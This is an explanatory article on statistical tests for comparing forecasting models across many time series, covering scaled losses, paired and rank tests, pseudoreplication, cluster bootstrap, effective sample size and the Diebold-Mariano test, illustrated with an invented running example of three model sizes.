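# Statistical tests for comparing forecasting models across many time series

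## What is compared: series, horizons, seeds and losses

A forecasting model predicts the future values of a time series, a sequence of observations ordered in time, such as one household's daily electricity use. Researchers usually compare two models by having both forecast data that neither has seen and averaging the errors. The averages depend on a limited number of series and on random choices made in training, so two equally good models will almost always have different averages. Statistical tests give the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Most of these tests were developed between the 1930s and the 1990s, and machine-learning researchers now apply them to benchmarks with many models and many series.

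The invented results below serve as a running example. Small, Medium and Large are models with the same design but 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. A researcher trained each model with two seeds and scored it on four daily series. Each cell gives the mean loss over the two seeds, with the losses for seed 1 and seed 2 in brackets. Lower is better.

| Series | Small | Medium | Large |
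|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | 0.94 (0.92, 0.96) | 0.91 (0.92, 0.90) | 0.87 (0.85, 0.89) |
| Bus passengers | 0.79 (0.80, 0.78) | 0.81 (0.83, 0.79) | 0.78 (0.75, 0.81) |
| Hospital admissions | 1.03 (1.02, 1.04) | 1.01 (1.04, 0.98) | 0.94 (0.90, 0.98) |
| Regional electricity load | 0.72 (0.70, 0.74) | 0.71 (0.73, 0.69) | 0.77 (0.74, 0.80) |
| Average | 0.87 (0.86, 0.88) | 0.86 (0.88, 0.84) | 0.84 (0.81, 0.87) |

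The averages fall as model size grows, so Large has the lowest. But Large does worst of the three on regional load, and Medium wins on seed 2, with 0.84 against 0.87. Large's lower average could therefore reflect a real difference or chance.

### Origins, test windows and seeds

Every forecast has a forecast origin, the last observation available to the model, and a horizon *h*, the number of time steps ahead being forecast. Suppose that in the example the origin is day 700 and each model forecasts the next 28 days, which are the test window. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, distinguish this fixed-origin set-up from a rolling-origin one, in which the evaluator moves the origin forward and collects several test windows from the same series.

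Evaluations differ in how many time windows they test. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses up to 20 windows on datasets with fewer than ten series and a single window on datasets with more than 2,000. It also avoids scoring the same dataset at several horizons, because the resulting tasks are correlated and add little information. Time series foundation models, which train once on a large and varied collection and then forecast new series without further training, are often tested on fewer periods. *Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) found that developers usually score them on one time split per series, and often on one prediction per series. With one window per series, nobody can check whether a ranking that held in winter also holds in summer.

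A model's architecture is its design, and its size is its number of parameters. The seed is the number that fixes the randomness of one training run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order in which the run goes through the data. Training one architecture at one size with two seeds produces two slightly different models, or checkpoints. Here each checkpoint forecasts all four series, so a favorable seed can improve the forecasts for all of them. Large did better with seed 1 than with seed 2 on every series. Published results also vary by seed. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares seven ways of setting aside validation data and reports results separately for each of its three seeds. One method gave the most accurate forecasts with two of the seeds, and a different method did with the third.

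A name such as "Large" can also cover choices other than the architecture. A 2026 position paper, *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, shows that choices researchers often treat as implementation details can affect results more than the choice of sequence-modelling layer. A test can establish that two trained systems differ in accuracy, but the feature a paper advertises may not be the cause.

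### Losses, and why they need a common scale

A loss is the number that scores a forecast's error. Write $y_t$ for the observed value at time $t$, $\hat y_t$ for the forecast, and $n$ for the number of forecasts. The two most common losses are the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |y_t - \hat y_t|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (y_t - \hat y_t)^2}.$$

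Many papers leave out the square root and report the mean squared error, MSE. Squaring gives large misses more weight. It also changes the best possible forecast, because the mean of the possible outcomes minimises squared error, while the median minimises absolute error. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score every model by MAE after training the proposed model on absolute error and its competitors on squared error, which gives the proposed model an unfair advantage.

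Both losses are in the units of the series, so averaging them across series can be misleading. Here are the MAEs behind the running table, averaged over seeds. The second column gives the error, on the training history, of a naive forecast that repeats the value from a week earlier.

| Series | Naive error | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity (kWh) | 2 | 1.88 | 1.82 | 1.74 |
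| Bus passengers | 500 | 395 | 405 | 390 |
| Hospital admissions | 10 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| Regional electricity load (MWh) | 3,000 | 2,160 | 2,130 | 2,310 |
| Average | | 642 | 637 | 678 |

Medium ranks first and Large last on these averages, because the regional load dominates them. If the load is recorded in gigawatt-hours instead of megawatt-hours, the averages become 102.3, 104.8 and 100.9, so Large ranks first and Medium last, though no forecast has changed.

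The usual remedy is to divide each series' error by a measure of how hard that series is to predict. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) does this with the naive error. For a series with $T$ training observations, a test window of $H$ steps and a seasonal period $m$ (here 7 days),

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

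For Large on household electricity, this gives 1.74 / 2 = 0.87, the figure in the running table. A value below 1 means the model's error was smaller than the naive forecast's error on the history. The scaled errors are comparable across series, and changing a series' units does not affect them.

MASE has weaknesses too. Its denominator is computed from the series' history, so a sudden jump at the forecast origin can push a model's MASE above 1 even when the model beats the naive forecast inside the test window. The denominator is zero if that history is constant. Hewamalage and colleagues add that a one-step naive error in the denominator makes MASE values from different horizons incomparable, since forecasts further ahead are harder. They also consider unscaled losses useful in some cases, for example when a retailer cares most about its highest-volume products. Ranking the models on each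 series avoids scales but discards the size of the gaps between models. Large's lead of 0.01 over Small on bus passengers then counts as much as its lead of 0.09 on hospital admissions.

### The vocabulary of a test

The loss differential between Small and Large (Large's loss minus Small's) is −0.07, −0.01, −0.09 and +0.05 on the four series, and −0.03 on average.

The **null hypothesis** is the statement a researcher tries to reject, normally that the two models are equally accurate. In the example, it could be that Large and Small are equally likely to win on any series of this kind. Shchur and colleagues use the same null hypothesis when they compare a model's win rate against another model with 0.5.

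The **p-value** is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the two models are equally good. If the four series are independent, then under the null hypothesis each model is equally likely to win each series, as in four tosses of a fair coin. Large won three, and the probability of three or more heads in four tosses is 5/16, so the p-value is about 0.31.

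The **significance level** is the threshold the researcher picks in advance, by convention 0.05. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below this threshold. The win count has a p-value of 0.31, so it gives no ground for preferring Large.

A **one-sided test** counts only results in one direction, here wins for Large. A **two-sided test** counts equally lopsided results in both directions, which doubles the example's p-value to 0.63. The choice can determine whether a result is significant. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) found that their model iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, and called the difference significant at a p-value of 0.05. The exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.029 one-sided and 0.057 two-sided. The one-sided p-value is legitimate only if the researchers chose the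 direction before they saw the results.

A **false positive** is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is true. If Small and Large were equally accurate, a test at the 0.05 level would still find a difference in up to 5% of studies like this one. Testing all three pairs of models raises the chance of at least one false positive, and Holm's correction, covered later, addresses this.

**Power** is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. A test that counts wins over four series has no power at the 0.05 level, because even four wins out of four give a two-sided p-value of 0.125. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) gives a real example of low power. It compares two groups of neural networks with the rule that tomorrow's S&P 500 close will equal today's. The rule had the lower squared error over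 966 trading days, but the test statistics were 1.35 and 1.15, which correspond to two-sided p-values of about 0.18 and 0.25. The paper rightly attributes this result to a lack of power and does not conclude that the forecasts are equally accurate.

### Three questions

Whether Large "beats" Small depends on the claim, and each claim has its own independent unit, the thing whose repetition counts as new evidence.

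| Question | Independent unit | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Do Small and Large differ on the bus series? | Time period | Diebold-Mariano test |
| Do they differ on series of this kind? | Series | Paired z-test or a rank test |
| Does accuracy rise steadily with size? | Series or trained model | Page test or Jonckheere-Terpstra test |

For the bus series alone, the evidence is the daily loss differentials in the test window. The Diebold-Mariano test compares their average with zero, allowing for correlation between neighbouring days. A significant result would apply only to bus passengers in this city. Another series could give the opposite result, since Small may really be the better model for regional load.

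For a claim about series in general, the 28 days of each window are combined into one differential per series, so the sample size is four. The paired z-test uses the average of those differentials, and rank tests use the order of the models on each series. With more than two models, the Friedman test uses all their ranks at once. The four series must resemble a sample from the kind of series that the claim covers.

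Separate tests on individual series do not directly show whether a model is better for that kind of series in general. That requires one test on the loss differentials of all the series together. *4Cast Lab* (2026) describes an application that picks a forecasting model for each series and compares it with a simple benchmark. On 59 series from the M4 forecasting competition, the chosen model had the lower RMSE on 69% one step ahead. By the Diebold-Mariano test, it was significantly better on 44% and significantly worse on 5%. Twelve steps ahead, it had the lower RMSE on 36% and was significantly better on 8%.

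A claim that larger models forecast better needs more than a gap between the smallest and largest, because Large could beat Small through a single jump from Medium to Large, with no gain before it. In the running table, the averages fall with size from 0.87 to 0.86 to 0.84, but only household electricity and hospital admissions show that order individually. Trend tests combine the evidence for a predicted order across all sizes. The Page test applies when every size is evaluated on the same series, and the Jonckheere-Terpstra test applies when the groups of results are independent, such as several training runs at each size.

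### How papers report comparisons

Many forecasting papers run no statistical tests. *STeP-TS* (2026) uses a common table format that shows the best result in each row in bold red, underlines the second-best, and counts how often each model comes first or second. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, argue that such tables now work as unofficial leaderboards. In their illustration of the format, three recent methods have MSEs of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on one dataset at a horizon of 96 steps, so the first would be in bold for a lead of 0.001.

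Leads of that size can be smaller than the variation between seeds. *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026) reports an MSE of 0.255 ± 0.003 for its own model on one dataset, against 0.256 ± 0.003 for the closest rival. On another dataset the rival leads, with 0.412 ± 0.005 against 0.417 ± 0.006. Other papers do not report the spread. *MSAR* (2026) answers "No" on statistical significance in its checklist. It has no error bars, confidence intervals or tests, and its improvements rest on point estimates.

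Brigato and colleagues measured how easily such rankings change. They trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets and compared five leading models. iTransformer had an average MSE of 0.57 across all the datasets, and the runner-up had 0.71. Without MotorImagery, the figures were 0.48 and 0.49. On a smaller set of six datasets, leaving out one horizon at a time produced three different winners. They also note that two large benchmarks, BasicTS+ and TFB, count wins without statistical tests. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the study, covers eight models and about 5,000 networks and again calls for statistical testing.

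Some papers do test for significance, and the meaning of their p-values depends on the unit of comparison. *DMSC* (2025) trains each model with five seeds in every setting and tests its improvements for significance. On four datasets, over 67.5% of the comparisons reached p < 0.05. Because the five values in each setting differ only in the seed, these p-values concern retraining on those four datasets and don't measure how the models would compare on others.

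## The z-test and the choice of independent unit

The paired z-test takes one loss differential per series and compares the average differential with the scatter of the differentials around it. Write $d_i$ for the differential on series $i$, $\bar d$ for the average over $N$ series and $s$ for the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{N}}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

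The denominator is the standard error, the typical distance between an average over $N$ series and the true average for series of that kind. If the models are equally accurate and $N$ is large, $z$ follows the standard normal distribution and falls outside ±1.96 by chance in 5% of studies.

Suppose a researcher scores models A and B on 40 series and expresses each loss differential as a percentage of A's loss. B's loss is 1.2% lower on average, and the 40 percentages have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The standard error is 4/√40 = 0.63, so *z* = 1.2/0.63 = 1.90 and the two-sided p-value is 0.058. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04% to 2.44%, so the data are compatible with anything from no gain to about twice the observed gain.

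The normal distribution gives a p-value that is slightly too small here, because it treats *s* as the true spread when the researcher estimated *s* from the same 40 numbers. Student's t distribution with *N* − 1 degrees of freedom accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate and raises the p-value to 0.065. The correction grows quickly as the sample shrinks. The 5% threshold is 2.02 with 40 series, 2.26 with ten and 3.18 with four. A researcher who used the normal threshold of 1.96 with only four series would reject a true null hypothesis 14% of the time. For Small and Large in the running example, the average differential of −0.03 has a standard error of 0.032. The ratio is −0.95, which gives p = 0.34 under the normal distribution and 0.41 under t. The two distributions nearly coincide for large samples, so t is suitable for any sample size.

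The t distribution is exact only if the differentials are normal, and a very large gain on one series can weaken the evidence for the better model. If B's gain on one series in the 40-series example rose from the average 1.2% to 40%, the average gain would rise to 2.17%, but the standard deviation would rise proportionally more, and *z* would fall from 1.90 to 1.87. Rank tests avoid this by ignoring or limiting the size of each difference.

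### Why pairing helps

Some series are harder to forecast than others for every model. In the running example, both Small and Large have their highest loss on hospital admissions, and the differential removes that shared difficulty. The variance of a difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B),$$

so the more closely the two models' losses move together across series, the smaller the variance. The losses of Small and Large have a correlation of 0.98. A test that treated the two columns as separate samples would have a standard error of 0.081 in place of 0.032, and it would need between six and seven times as many series to reach the same precision.

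Pairing requires both models to forecast exactly the same target values. If one model skips series with missing data, or starts its test windows a day later, the covariance term no longer applies to the comparison.

### Win rates and directional accuracy

A researcher may know only how often B beat A. With *n* comparisons and an observed win rate *p*, the test against 50% is

$$z = \frac{p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}.$$

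The 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss, 0.5 × 0.5. The null hypothesis fixes this variance, so it doesn't have to be estimated, and the test uses the normal distribution rather than the t distribution. The normal distribution is still an approximation. If B wins on 26 of 40 series, *p* is 0.65 and *z* is again 1.90, with a p-value of 0.058. The exact binomial calculation gives 0.081. For a few dozen comparisons, the exact calculation is better.

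The same formula applies to directional accuracy, the share of forecasts that get the direction of the next change right. Financial benchmarks such as *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) test it against 50%. That baseline is fair only if rises and falls are equally common. In a market that rose on 54% of days, a rule that always predicts a rise scores 54%.

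A model that calls the direction correctly on 52% of 1,000 days has *z* = 1.26 and a p-value of 0.21. With the same 52% on 10,000 forecasts, *z* is 4.0 and the p-value is below 0.0001. But if the 10,000 forecasts cover ten currencies on the same 1,000 days, and most of the currencies rise and fall together against the dollar, they contain much less evidence than 10,000 independent forecasts would, and a *z* of 4.0 is too high.

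### What counts as one observation

Both formulas divide by the square root of a count, and both are valid only if the items counted are independent. Treating correlated measurements as independent is called **pseudoreplication**. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert defined the term in 1984 and found the error in 48% of the studies he examined that used statistical tests. In a typical case, a researcher treats two of four fish tanks, measures many fish in each tank, and uses the number of fish as the sample size. Measuring more fish makes each tank's average more precise, but the experiment still has only two treated tanks.

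The same error arises in forecast evaluations in several ways. Suppose the researcher with 40 series scores each one at four horizons and enters 160 differentials into the test. In the extreme case, the four differentials from each series are identical, so the additional 120 add no information. The average and the standard deviation hardly change, but the standard error halves, so *z* rises from 1.90 to 3.79 and the p-value drops from 0.058 to 0.00015.

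Real results from one series are similar without being identical. If each series contributes *m* differentials and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than the formula assumes by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With *m* = 4 and ρ = 0.8 the factor is 3.4, so the 160 differentials carry as much information as about 47 independent ones. The extra horizons add only about as much evidence as seven more series would. The naive *z* is too large by a factor of √3.4 ≈ 1.84. A test whose *z* is twice as large as it should be rejects a true null hypothesis in 33% of studies instead of 5%.

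Overlapping test windows can be almost as redundant as copies. If two windows of *W* independent values start *h* steps apart, their averages have a correlation of exactly (*W* − *h*)/*W*, the fraction of values they share (Lee, 2026, *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*). Neighbouring 36-month averages of investment returns share 35 months, so their correlation is 0.97 even if the monthly returns are independent. Roughly the same holds for forecasts. If an evaluator moves the origin forward by one day and scores another 28-day window, 27 of the 28 target days are the same. The model makes new forecasts for those days, but from nearly the same history.

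Several tasks built from one dataset, such as hourly and daily versions of the same electricity records, overlap in a less visible way, as do repeated training runs. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) describes an image classification study that compared rules for choosing which version of a trained network to keep. Nine combinations of dataset and training condition, with five seeds for each and two ways of applying every rule, made 90 pairs of results. But the two ways of applying a rule used the same trained networks, and one of the nine combinations was a late, exploratory addition, which left at most eight independent units. Counted that way, the improvement could not be distinguished from noise. Ahmadian had specified the test before noticing the problem, so planning a test in advance does not prevent choosing the wrong unit.

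### A measurement of the damage

Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured how often the error produces false positives in classification, where a model names an activity, such as walking or sitting, from a short window of sensor data. They simulated pairs of classifiers that were both correct 80% of the time, so every significant difference was a false positive. Each simulated person had two recordings, cut into windows of 64 samples with 0%, 50% or 75% overlap. The researchers tested 1,000 to 2,000 simulated test sets per condition at the 0.05 level.

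| Overlap between windows | False positives, windows treated as independent | False positives, corrected for correlation over time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 16.9% | 7.2% |

These rates apply to claims about the recordings at hand. The correction for correlation over time works well up to 50% overlap and leaves slightly too many false positives at 75%. A second simulation tested claims about people outside the sample, with differences among the simulated people and among their recordings. Treating windows as independent then gave 72.4% false positives, and correcting for correlation over time only reduced this to 66.2%. Averaging the difference within each person and running a paired t-test across people brought the rate to 5.5%.

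The 72.4% arises because thousands of windows give a very precise estimate of how two classifiers compare on these particular people. One classifier will usually do slightly better on this group even if the two are equally good across the population, and with so many windows the test finds that small gap significant. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) similarly found that, in simulated data from people recorded over long periods, a window-level analysis rejected a true null hypothesis 70–80% of the time, compared with 2.5–10% for a test designed around the participants.

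Shi and colleagues also compared two real classifiers on HARTH, a set of movement recordings from 22 people. Raising the overlap between windows from 0% to 75% multiplied the number of test windows by 3.95 but the information about the accuracy difference by only 1.75. On a second dataset with 51 people, the information grew by a factor of 1.87 to 1.94. Because the overlapping windows did add some information, dividing the number of windows by four would have over-corrected.

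The choice of unit mattered more than the overlap. On HARTH, the estimated accuracy difference was +0.07 percentage points both for the recordings at hand and for new people. The interval ran from −0.36 to +0.50 for the recordings and from −4.55 to +4.69 for new people, which is more than ten times as wide. The narrow interval suggests that the classifiers are practically tied, but the wide one allows either to be better by more than four points.

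The percentages may not carry over to forecasting, where errors are numbers instead of right-or-wrong answers and the overlap takes a different form. The structure does carry over, with series in place of people. A claim that Large beats Small "on series of this kind" corresponds to the claim about new people, and more test windows on the same four series cannot show whether it is true.

### Getting back to the right unit

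The most direct remedy is to average correlated results so that each independent unit contributes one number. *KAIROS* (Feng, Lan and colleagues, 2025) did this to compare its foundation model, Kairos, with a rival called Sundial. The benchmark, GIFT-Eval, has 97 forecasting tasks, but they come from only 28 datasets, evaluated at different sampling frequencies and horizons. For each task, the paper took the logarithm of the ratio of Kairos's MASE to Sundial's. It then averaged the logarithms within each dataset and counted a negative average as a win for Kairos.

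| Unit | Wins for Kairos | Win rate | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 64 of 97 | 66% | 0.002 (z-test, *z* = 3.15) |
| Source dataset | 20 of 28 | 71% | 0.036 (exact test) |

The p-value for tasks comes from applying the z-test as if all 97 tasks were independent. Feng and colleagues reported the p-value for datasets. Kairos won a larger share of the datasets than of the tasks, but the evidence from datasets is far weaker because there are fewer of them. After Holm's correction for the study's four comparisons, the p-value for datasets rises to 0.071 and is no longer significant. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the same 28 averages, which also uses the size of the differences, gave 0.040 after correction. The evidence that Kairos outperforms Sundial is therefore borderline, although it looks overwhelming when the tasks are treated as independent.

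Averaging also changes what is being tested, because each dataset now counts once, however many tasks it supplied. Where Kairos lost, its error was on average 12.3% higher than Sundial's by task and 8.0% higher by dataset. The second figure is the right one for a claim about a typical dataset. Even the 28 datasets may not be fully independent, since two of them can cover the same region or years, and correlation between different series has to be handled separately.

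The **cluster bootstrap** keeps all the individual results but resamples whole units. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, recommends resampling groups of test examples whenever the data are clustered. Fang and Mengaldo (2026) use this procedure in *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems*, which compares four training methods on forecasts of a simulated chaotic system. They evaluated the methods on 21,146 short windows in which the system was hard to predict, taken from 13,111 forecast trajectories. Because windows from the same trajectory are correlated, they counted each method's wins per trajectory, drew 13,111 trajectories at random with replacement, and recomputed the win rates. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Their own method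 won 42.4% of the windows (95% interval 41.7% to 43.1%), compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Treating all 21,146 windows as independent would give the same interval to one decimal place, because a trajectory contributes only 1.6 windows on average. Overlap between trajectories is probably a larger problem. The test data are about 15,000 time steps long, and the researchers started forecasts from 14,778 of them. Each forecast runs for up to 80 steps, so neighbouring trajectories cover almost the same stretch of the simulation. Resampling long blocks of consecutive starting points would account for that overlap and would probably widen the interval. The method's 14.3-point lead over its closest rival may well hold up after this correction, but the published interval is too narrow to show it.

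A cluster bootstrap also needs a fair number of clusters. Shi and colleagues warn that its reliability is limited even with their 22 people as clusters. With four series, there are only 35 distinct bootstrap samples.

When the claim concerns one long series, there are no other units to average over or resample. The usual remedy is to replace the number of forecasts with an **effective sample size**, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, compare weather models this way. At each point on the map they compute the difference between two models' scores for every forecast date, and they measure the correlation $r_1$ between one date's difference and the next. Then

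$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-r_1}{1+r_1}.$$

The t-test uses the effective sample size $N_{\text{eff}}$ in place of $N$ in both the standard error and the degrees of freedom. With 400 forecast dates, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 133 at a correlation of 0.5 and 44 at a correlation of 0.8.

The formula assumes that correlation decays geometrically, so that dates two steps apart have correlation $r_1^2$, dates three steps apart $r_1^3$, and so on. Under this assumption, correlation multiplies the variance of the average by $(1+r_1)/(1-r_1)$. When the assumption is wrong, the formula can overstate or understate the variance. For 28-day averages of independent daily values, with the window moving one day at a time, correlation falls linearly to zero at 28 steps. The variance then grows by a factor of 28, but the formula gives 55. For 1,000 such windows, the formula gives an effective sample size of 18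 instead of about 36. The formula can understate the variance when daily data have a weekly pattern. For example, if the loss differentials of neighbouring days are uncorrelated but those a week apart are positively correlated, $r_1$ is zero and the formula makes no correction. The Diebold-Mariano test handles such cases by estimating the long-run variance, which includes correlations at longer gaps.

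## The Diebold-Mariano test on one series

The effective-sample-size formula estimates all the correlation in a series from the correlation between neighbouring dates. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a more general method in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). Their test compares two sets of forecasts of one series. The null hypothesis is that both have the same expected loss. The test uses only the forecast errors, so it works with any loss function and with forecasts of unknown origin, such as survey answers.

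### Building the statistic

The test requires a sequence of forecasts at one horizon. A single forecast origin, such as day 700 in the running example, does not provide one, because the 28 forecasts made there all have different horizons. The evaluator instead moves the origin forward one day at a time and keeps, for example, the two-day-ahead forecast from each origin.

Write $e_{A,t}$ and $e_{B,t}$ for the errors of models A and B on day $t$, and $L$ for the loss function. The loss differential is

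$$d_t = L(e_{A,t}) - L(e_{B,t}),$$

and under the null hypothesis its expected value is zero. The evaluator has $n$ differentials with average $\bar d$ and needs to know how far $\bar d$ could stray from zero by chance. If the differentials have the same average and the same pattern of correlation throughout the test period, the variance of $\bar d$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\gamma_k\right].$$

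Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differentials, and $\gamma_k$ is the autocovariance at lag $k$, the covariance between two differentials $k$ steps apart. Without the sum, the formula would give the variance of an average of uncorrelated differentials. Positive autocovariances make the variance larger. As $n$ grows, the bracket approaches the **long-run variance**, $\omega^2 = \gamma_0 + 2(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \dots)$.

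Nobody can estimate all these autocovariances from $n$ numbers, so Diebold and Mariano cut the sum short. Suppose a model forecasts two days ahead. Its forecast for Wednesday dates from Monday and misses whatever happens on Tuesday and Wednesday. Its forecast for Thursday dates from Tuesday and misses the events of Wednesday and Thursday. Wednesday's surprise enters both errors, so the errors are correlated. The forecast for Friday dates from Wednesday and shares no surprise with the first one. In general, the errors of the best possible *h*-step forecasts under squared loss are uncorrelated once the target dates are at least *h* steps apart. The estimate therefore stops at lag $h-1$:

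$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k, \qquad \hat\gamma_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-k}-\bar d).$$

The Diebold-Mariano statistic is the average differential divided by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the Diebold-Mariano statistic follows the standard normal distribution for large $n$, so values outside ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

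Suppose the models Large and Small each forecast the number of bus passengers two days ahead, for ten days. The table shows Large's absolute error minus Small's, so a negative number means Large was more accurate.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential (passengers) | −50 | −40 | −10 | 10 | −30 | −60 | −40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The average is −20. The variance is 680 and the lag-one autocovariance is 280, so the long-run variance is 680 + 2 × 280 = 1,240. The standard error is √(1,240/10) = 11.1 passengers, the statistic is −1.80 and the two-sided p-value is 0.073. An ordinary t-test on the same ten numbers, which ignores the correlation, gives −2.30 and a p-value of 0.047.

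Ten days are far too few for the normal distribution, and the estimated long-run variance is too small on average because the deviations are measured from the sample's own average. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed two corrections in 1997. They multiply the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compare the result with Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For the bus forecasts the factor is 0.85, the statistic shrinks to −1.52 and the p-value rises to 0.16. With one-step forecasts the corrected test is identical to the ordinary t-test.

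The factor matters most when the horizon is long compared with the test period. With 100 forecasts made 12 steps ahead, it is 0.885, so the uncorrected statistic must exceed 2.24 to be significant at the 5% level. With 24 forecasts at the same horizon, the factor is 0.52 and the uncorrected statistic must exceed 3.98.

The cut-off at lag $h-1$ assumes that the forecasts are nearly optimal. For a two-day horizon, the formula includes autocorrelation only at lag one, so it also misses the weekly pattern described in the previous section. An evaluator who finds correlation at longer lags has to extend the sum or use one of the other variance estimates below.

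### Negative variance estimates

The estimate $\hat\omega^2$ can be zero or negative. For example, if $h$ is 2 and the lag-one autocovariance is −0.6 times the variance, $\hat\omega^2$ is −0.2 times the variance. The statistic is then undefined because it requires the square root of $\hat\omega^2$.

Diebold and Mariano expected this to be rare. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated 10,000 pairs of forecasts for each of many settings and found that it happens often when the test period is short and the horizon is long. The table gives their results for equally accurate six-step-ahead forecasts with moderately correlated errors. The tests were at the 10% level, so the false positive rate should ideally be 10%.

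| Number of forecasts | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative variance estimates | 41% | 19% | 6% | 1% |
| False positives if a negative estimate counts as a rejection | 46% | 32% | 22% | 15% |
| False positives if it counts as a non-rejection | 6% | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| False positives with weights that decline with the lag | 35% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| False positives with the periodogram estimate | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% |

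Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test automatically rejects. The Bartlett kernel, which uses declining weights, guarantees that the estimate is not negative, but the estimate is still far too small in short samples.

The best results came from a test that Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone proposed in 2016. It estimates the long-run variance from the slow movements in the differentials, using cycles that fit once, twice and up to *m* times into the test period:

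$$\hat\omega^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t\, e^{-2\pi i jt/n}\right|^2.$$

This estimate is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. The critical values also change, because **fixed-smoothing** theory allows for the randomness of a variance estimated from only *m* cycles, whereas the usual theory treats the estimate as the true variance. Under fixed-smoothing theory, the statistic follows Student's t distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom. A common choice for *m* is the cube root of *n*, rounded down. For the ten bus forecasts, *m* is 2, the long-run variance is 1,661 and the statistic is −1.55. With four degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.20.

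Harvey and colleagues recommend the corrected Diebold-Mariano test for one-step forecasts and the periodogram test for longer horizons. At one step, the corrected test's variance estimate cannot be negative, and the test has more power. With 16 forecasts, it detected the simulated difference 82% of the time, against 66% for the periodogram test. At six steps, the periodogram test detected the difference more often, 55% of the time against 39%, even when the comparison counted negative variance estimates as non-rejections and adjusted both tests to the same rate of false positives.

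### Strongly correlated differentials

Fixed-smoothing critical values work only if the correlation between differentials fades quickly compared with the length of the test period. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated two forecasts of a series that depends on a slowly moving predictor. One forecast uses the predictor but leaves out a constant, and the other is always the series' long-run average. They adjusted the constant to make the two forecasts equally accurate or to give the first a fixed advantage. They then varied the predictor's persistence, or how strongly its value carries over from one period to the next.

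The table shows how often the periodogram test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level with 50 forecasts and *m* = 3.

| Persistence | Forecasts equally accurate | First forecast better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 67% |

As the differentials become more persistent, the test first loses its power. At a persistence of 0.75, it rejects equal accuracy about as often when the forecasts are equally accurate as when one is better. At 0.99, it rejects two-thirds of the time in both cases, so a significant result is not evidence that one forecast is better. The long-run average of the differentials is hard to estimate because 50 highly correlated values contain only a few separate ups and downs.

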